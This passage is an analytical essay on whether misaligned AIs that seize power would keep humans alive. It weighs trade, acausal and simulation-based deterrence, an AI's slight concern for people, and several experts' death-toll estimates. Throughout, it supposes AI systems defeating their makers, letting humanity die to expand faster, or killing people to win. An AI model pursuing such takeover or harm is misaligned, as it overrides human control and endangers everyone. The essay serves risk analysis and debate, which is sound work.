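The AI could well gain more by selling stored copies of people than by keeping them alive. Another reader of the notes argued that an AI with scans of everyone's brains could sell to almost any buyer, including curious ones who didn't care whether people were happy. It would lose only buyers who insisted that humans had gone on living in their original solar system. In the example above, suppose stored copies would fetch 90% of the price and take a trillionth of the AI's resources to make. Keeping people physically alive would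 then bring in an extra one part in 100 billion, but the month's delay would lose the AI more than that, so it would scan people and let their bodies die.

Greenblatt replies that the two options differ less than this. He thinks most of the loss in both cases comes from the delay while the AI gathers people up, whether to scan them or to shelter them. He also expects buyers who care about humans to care about what humans want, and most people don't want an AI to upload them by force. If he is right about the delay, keeping people alive could be the better investment. But scanning needs no farms or housing, and an AI that had never met a buyer would have to guess which kind of buyer was more common.

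### Trade without contact

Some of the trade Greenblatt has in mind is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do, and each does the other a favour because it expects one in return. An AI that had defeated its makers might reason that other civilisations had kept control of their AIs, and that some of these civilisations would reward an AI that spared its makers.

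The best-known version uses simulations. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that if humans succeed in building an AI that shares their values, they should later use a small part of their wealth to simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. The simulations would be good enough to fool an AI that had only just become able to take over. Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and notes that Bostrom discussed it briefly in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

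Such an AI would pass the test if it prevented other dangerous AIs, left humans alone and changed its own code so that it would let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It would have to make this change before it was smart enough to tell whether its world was real. The simulators would then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. An AI that harmed people would get, at best, a computer to run on.

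A real AI that had just taken over could not rule out that it was inside one of these tests. Let q be its estimate of the chance that it is. Sparing people gains it ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses it the Earth if it isn't, so an AI that simply wants as many planets as possible should spare them if

**10q > 1 − q**

This holds whenever q is above one in eleven, or about 9%. The AI doesn't have to care about people or think that it is probably in a simulation.

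However, one planet is much too small a reward. Ord's figures imply that a month's delay puts about a quarter of a galaxy out of reach, or some 25 billion stars if the galaxy is like the Milky Way. To give the AI the same tenfold return, the simulators would have to offer it about two and a half galaxies. That is still only about one part in 8 billion of what a successful civilisation could reach, so the proposal is still viable, but the humans would have to be much more generous.

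### Objections to the simulation argument

Soares has criticized many versions of this argument. He sees no particular reason why whoever ran a simulation would reward an AI for kindness to humans rather than for pursuing its own goals well or making corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that an AI on Earth would naturally suspect that descendants of people on Earth were running the simulation, and that these descendants would have more reason than most to test whether an AI is kind to humans.

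A deeper objection is that the survivors may be too rare to pay enough. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches in which chance events turn out differently. Soares thinks a 20% chance of humanity building a safe AI doesn't imply that it succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from today, because the 20% may only reflect ignorance about whether the problem is easy or hard. If the problem is too hard for present-day humanity, humanity fails in nearly every branch. If success required 75 fair coin tosses to land the right way, humanity would survive in only about one branch in 4 × 10²², and Soares calculates that the survivors would struggle to buy the others a single star even if they spent everything they had.

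Matolcsi asks why the count should start today and not 200 years ago, when history could still have taken a very different course. Soares replies that going back further, or including alien species, adds survivors but also gives them far more doomed civilisations to rescue, and so less reason to choose ours. How serious this problem is depends on how many civilisations manage to control their AIs, which nobody knows.

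Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on Matolcsi's post, pointed out that an AI that took control could also run simulations, and use them to reassure its younger self. Suppose humans had only a 0.1% chance of keeping control, and would run a million simulations if they did. The AI would win 999 times as often, so it would need only 100,000 simulations in which young AIs are free to do as they like. A young AI would then be about 99% sure that nobody would reward it for sparing people.

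Greenblatt thinks a sensible AI would not be swayed by the number of copies, and would consider how much it could gain or lose by its choice. Matolcsi largely agrees, and adds that the reward would take more resources than the simulations. An AI that wants only planets cannot profit by outbidding people who would happily give up ten planets to save one. This seems to answer Bushnaq if the survivors are common enough to provide the reward, but that condition is open to Soares's objection about the branches.

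The survivors also might not keep their word. Matolcsi wants to commit himself now because he fears that in a million years, with his friends safe, he would no longer think the deal worthwhile. The decision theorist Wei Dai replied that nothing people do today can bind their successors. He compared the commitment to a child's vow to spend all his future money on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Another commenter advised people to promise only to think the matter over later, because such trades could expose them to blackmail.

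Even if all these answers succeed, the young AI has to be able to bind itself and its successors, and it has to follow the argument before it kills anyone. A reward after the takeover would matter little if the AI needed to kill people to win, or if it had already released a virus in its first week.

### What slight concern changes

An AI that cares slightly about people has a reason to spare them even if no buyer or simulator gives it one. That concern would make almost no difference during a struggle for power, but it could decide whether the AI spares them once it has secure control.

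Christiano thinks an AI would quite likely care about humans a little. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and he notes that people willingly give up far more than that for all sorts of purposes, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects AIs to have similarly messy preferences, and could see the chance that an AI cares a little falling to 50%, but not to 10%. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it.

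An AI that cares slightly about humans may still not act on that care. One of Greenblatt's readers objected that he had inferred, without justification, that such an AI would give humans a small share of its resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, and has no taste for variety, buys only peaches rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. In the same way, an AI might put some value on the Earth and still prefer one more galaxy, however many it already had.

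An example from another of Greenblatt's readers shows how much depends on this. The reader imagined an AI that counts each human death as −1 and each star it can use as +1,000, and supposed that it would slow down to save people. Eight billion deaths would then be as bad as losing 8 million stars. But a month's delay loses about 25 billion stars, so this AI would wait at most about 14 minutes and would let everyone die rather than wait a month. An AI willing to give up a fixed billionth of its resources could wait about five years.

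Greenblatt answers that he means the second kind of slight concern, in which an AI would still set aside a billionth of its resources after learning how much it had. He concedes that an AI which values only the final arrangement of matter would not spare people, since it would see them only as part of the starting arrangement. But he points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critic replies that this reflects a human insensitivity to scale, which a superintelligence would be unlikely to share because it would interfere with other abilities.

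The critic is right that an AI with a small preference for keeping people alive would not automatically devote a small share of its resources to it. But an AI could understand how large a galaxy is and still refuse to kill for one. Many people treat killing as something they may not do, whatever they would gain, and an AI trained on human writing could learn a weak version of that rule. The rule might not last, because, as the critic also noted, a long plan gives an AI many chances to change its mind. If it had a 99% chance of keeping to the rule at each of 1,000 decisions, it would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of keeping to it throughout.

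An AI that cared slightly about people might care as much about whales, forests or many things nobody has thought of, and all of these would compete for the same resources. It might also accept a substitute for people, which one reader compared to wanting a pet and settling for a plush toy. Greenblatt agrees that an AI could have odd small preferences about what to do with the Earth, but thinks it could easily satisfy those and keep people alive somewhere else.

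### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

The best-documented estimate of deaths depends mostly on these small reasons. In his 2025 Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, an average of about 50% of people now living will die, and the chance of extinction is about 25%. By extinction he means that the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
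| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| AIs that actively want to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |
| The takeover itself and keeping power afterwards | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. Since 35% of 75% is about 26%, the expected death toll across all cases is roughly 50% of people.

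He doesn't show how he reached 35%, but his other figures give a similar result. Expansion that doesn't kill everyone accounts for about 14 percentage points of deaths, or 16% of people in those cases. His takeover figure implies about 21%, excluding extinction, and active malice might add 3%. If these causes act independently, 64% of people survive all three and 36% die.

The figures for expansion depend on two guesses. Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs have at least a small motivation to spare people at 85%, and the chance that this motivation fails to save them at about 20%. It could fail because the AI is impatient, is racing a rival, or never gets round to acting on it, as people and organisations rarely attend to very minor goals even when these are easy to reach. Multiplying 85% by the 80% chance that the motivation succeeds gives 68%, so people have about a 70% chance of surviving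 the expansion. He then lowers the failure rate to about 15%, because he thinks there is a 30% chance that AIs would care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on people.

### Changing the main guess

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AIs would have some motivation to spare people, which leaves 15% for AIs with none. He agrees that AIs without that motivation would let everyone die if they held all the power. His estimate for extinction through expansion is also 15%. He doesn't derive it from the 85%, but the match makes it easy to see how an error in the 85% would affect the extinction estimate.

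The table keeps his 15% failure rate and assumes that the AI has all the power and wants to expand.

| Chance of at least a small motivation | No motivation, so everyone dies | A motivation exists but fails | Chance of mass deaths or extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 15% | 13% | 28% |
| 75% | 25% | 11% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 8% | 58% |
| 12.5% | 88% | 2% | 89% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

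The 12.5% row represents the reader who was sceptical about aliens, who found Greenblatt's reasoning sensible but could not give more than 10% to 15% to all the small motivations together. Even if this reader and Greenblatt agreed about everything else, their estimates could be as far apart as 28% and 89%.

Greenblatt later became less optimistic. In the comments, he put the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. It isn't clear whether the second figure covers expansion alone. If it does, it replaces the 15% in his original sum, and the total chance of extinction rises to about 34%. The new figures nearly match those in the 75% row, although he doesn't say he lowered the 85%. He attributes much of the change to uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

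In the same comment, he estimated the two motivations separately. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping people alive, and a 75% chance that trade would give them reason to. If the two were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one applied, close to his original 85%. But he accepts that they are correlated, since if few AIs are kind, few aliens probably are either. The 75% also assumes that AIs take such trade seriously and that nobody pays more for a different outcome. If that assumption held only half the time, the combined chance, still treating the two as independent, would fall to about 59%.

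For a wholly indifferent AI, the 35% drops out because it consists of concern for people, which leaves only trade as a reason to keep them alive. Even if Greenblatt's 75% applied unconditionally, the chance of mass deaths or extinction through expansion would be 36%. If the conditions held only half the time, it would be 68%. He would also have to remove the 4% for AIs that actively want to kill, but that changes the estimate much less.

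### Other people's numbers

Other estimates are harder to compare because they don't all measure the same thing.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt, original | What happens if AIs take over | 25% chance of extinction, 50% of people die on average |
| Christiano | What happens if AIs take over | 50% chance that billions die |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | What happens if people rush to build superintelligence | Everyone's death is by far the likeliest outcome |
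| Levin | All outcomes, with or without a takeover | 29% extinction or nearly so, 8% between 1% and 99% die, 63% under 1% die |

Christiano's 50% is the chance that billions of people die, while Greenblatt's 50% is the average share of humanity that dies. If "billions" means at least 2 billion, Christiano's figure is consistent with an average of anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5% of humanity. The average is lowest if exactly 2 billion people die half the time and nobody dies otherwise, and highest if everyone dies half the time and just under 2 billion die the rest of the time. Greenblatt's average is well within that range, so the two may hardly disagree.

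In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give no numerical estimate. They say the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not express complete certainty, and they compare it to warning a friend who is about to drink poison. They differ from Greenblatt mostly over whether an AI would have a small motivation that led it to keep people alive. Soares accepts that an AI might store people's minds or even let a few people live on, but he counts most such outcomes as death.

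Levin starts from all possible futures, including those where humans stay in charge. He then says that about 89% of people would die on average if AIs took over. His own figures reproduce this if half the people die in the 8% of middle cases and takeovers happen only in the cases where more than 1% of people die:

**(29 + 4) ÷ (29 + 8) = 33 ÷ 37 ≈ 89%**

This appears to leave out takeovers that kill few people. If AIs take over peacefully in some of the 63% of futures where under 1% of people die, the denominator should include those futures too. If they make up 20 of the 63 percentage points, the average falls to 33 ÷ 57, or 58%. If they make up 29, it falls to 50%, the same as Greenblatt's. So Levin's probabilities for every level of death could be right and still give Greenblatt's average, depending on how many of the futures with few deaths are takeovers. Levin may think such takeovers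 are very rare, which would justify his figure, but then that belief accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates.

These numbers are all guesses, because no one has observed a takeover, a buyer of human minds or a superintelligence that gives humans a billionth of its concern. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. He thinks a change in expected deaths from 25% to 90% probably shouldn't affect what most people do, because a takeover would be terrible in either case. One participant in the 2023 discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* first gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about a third after thinking about it "a bit more", and eventually to about 20%.
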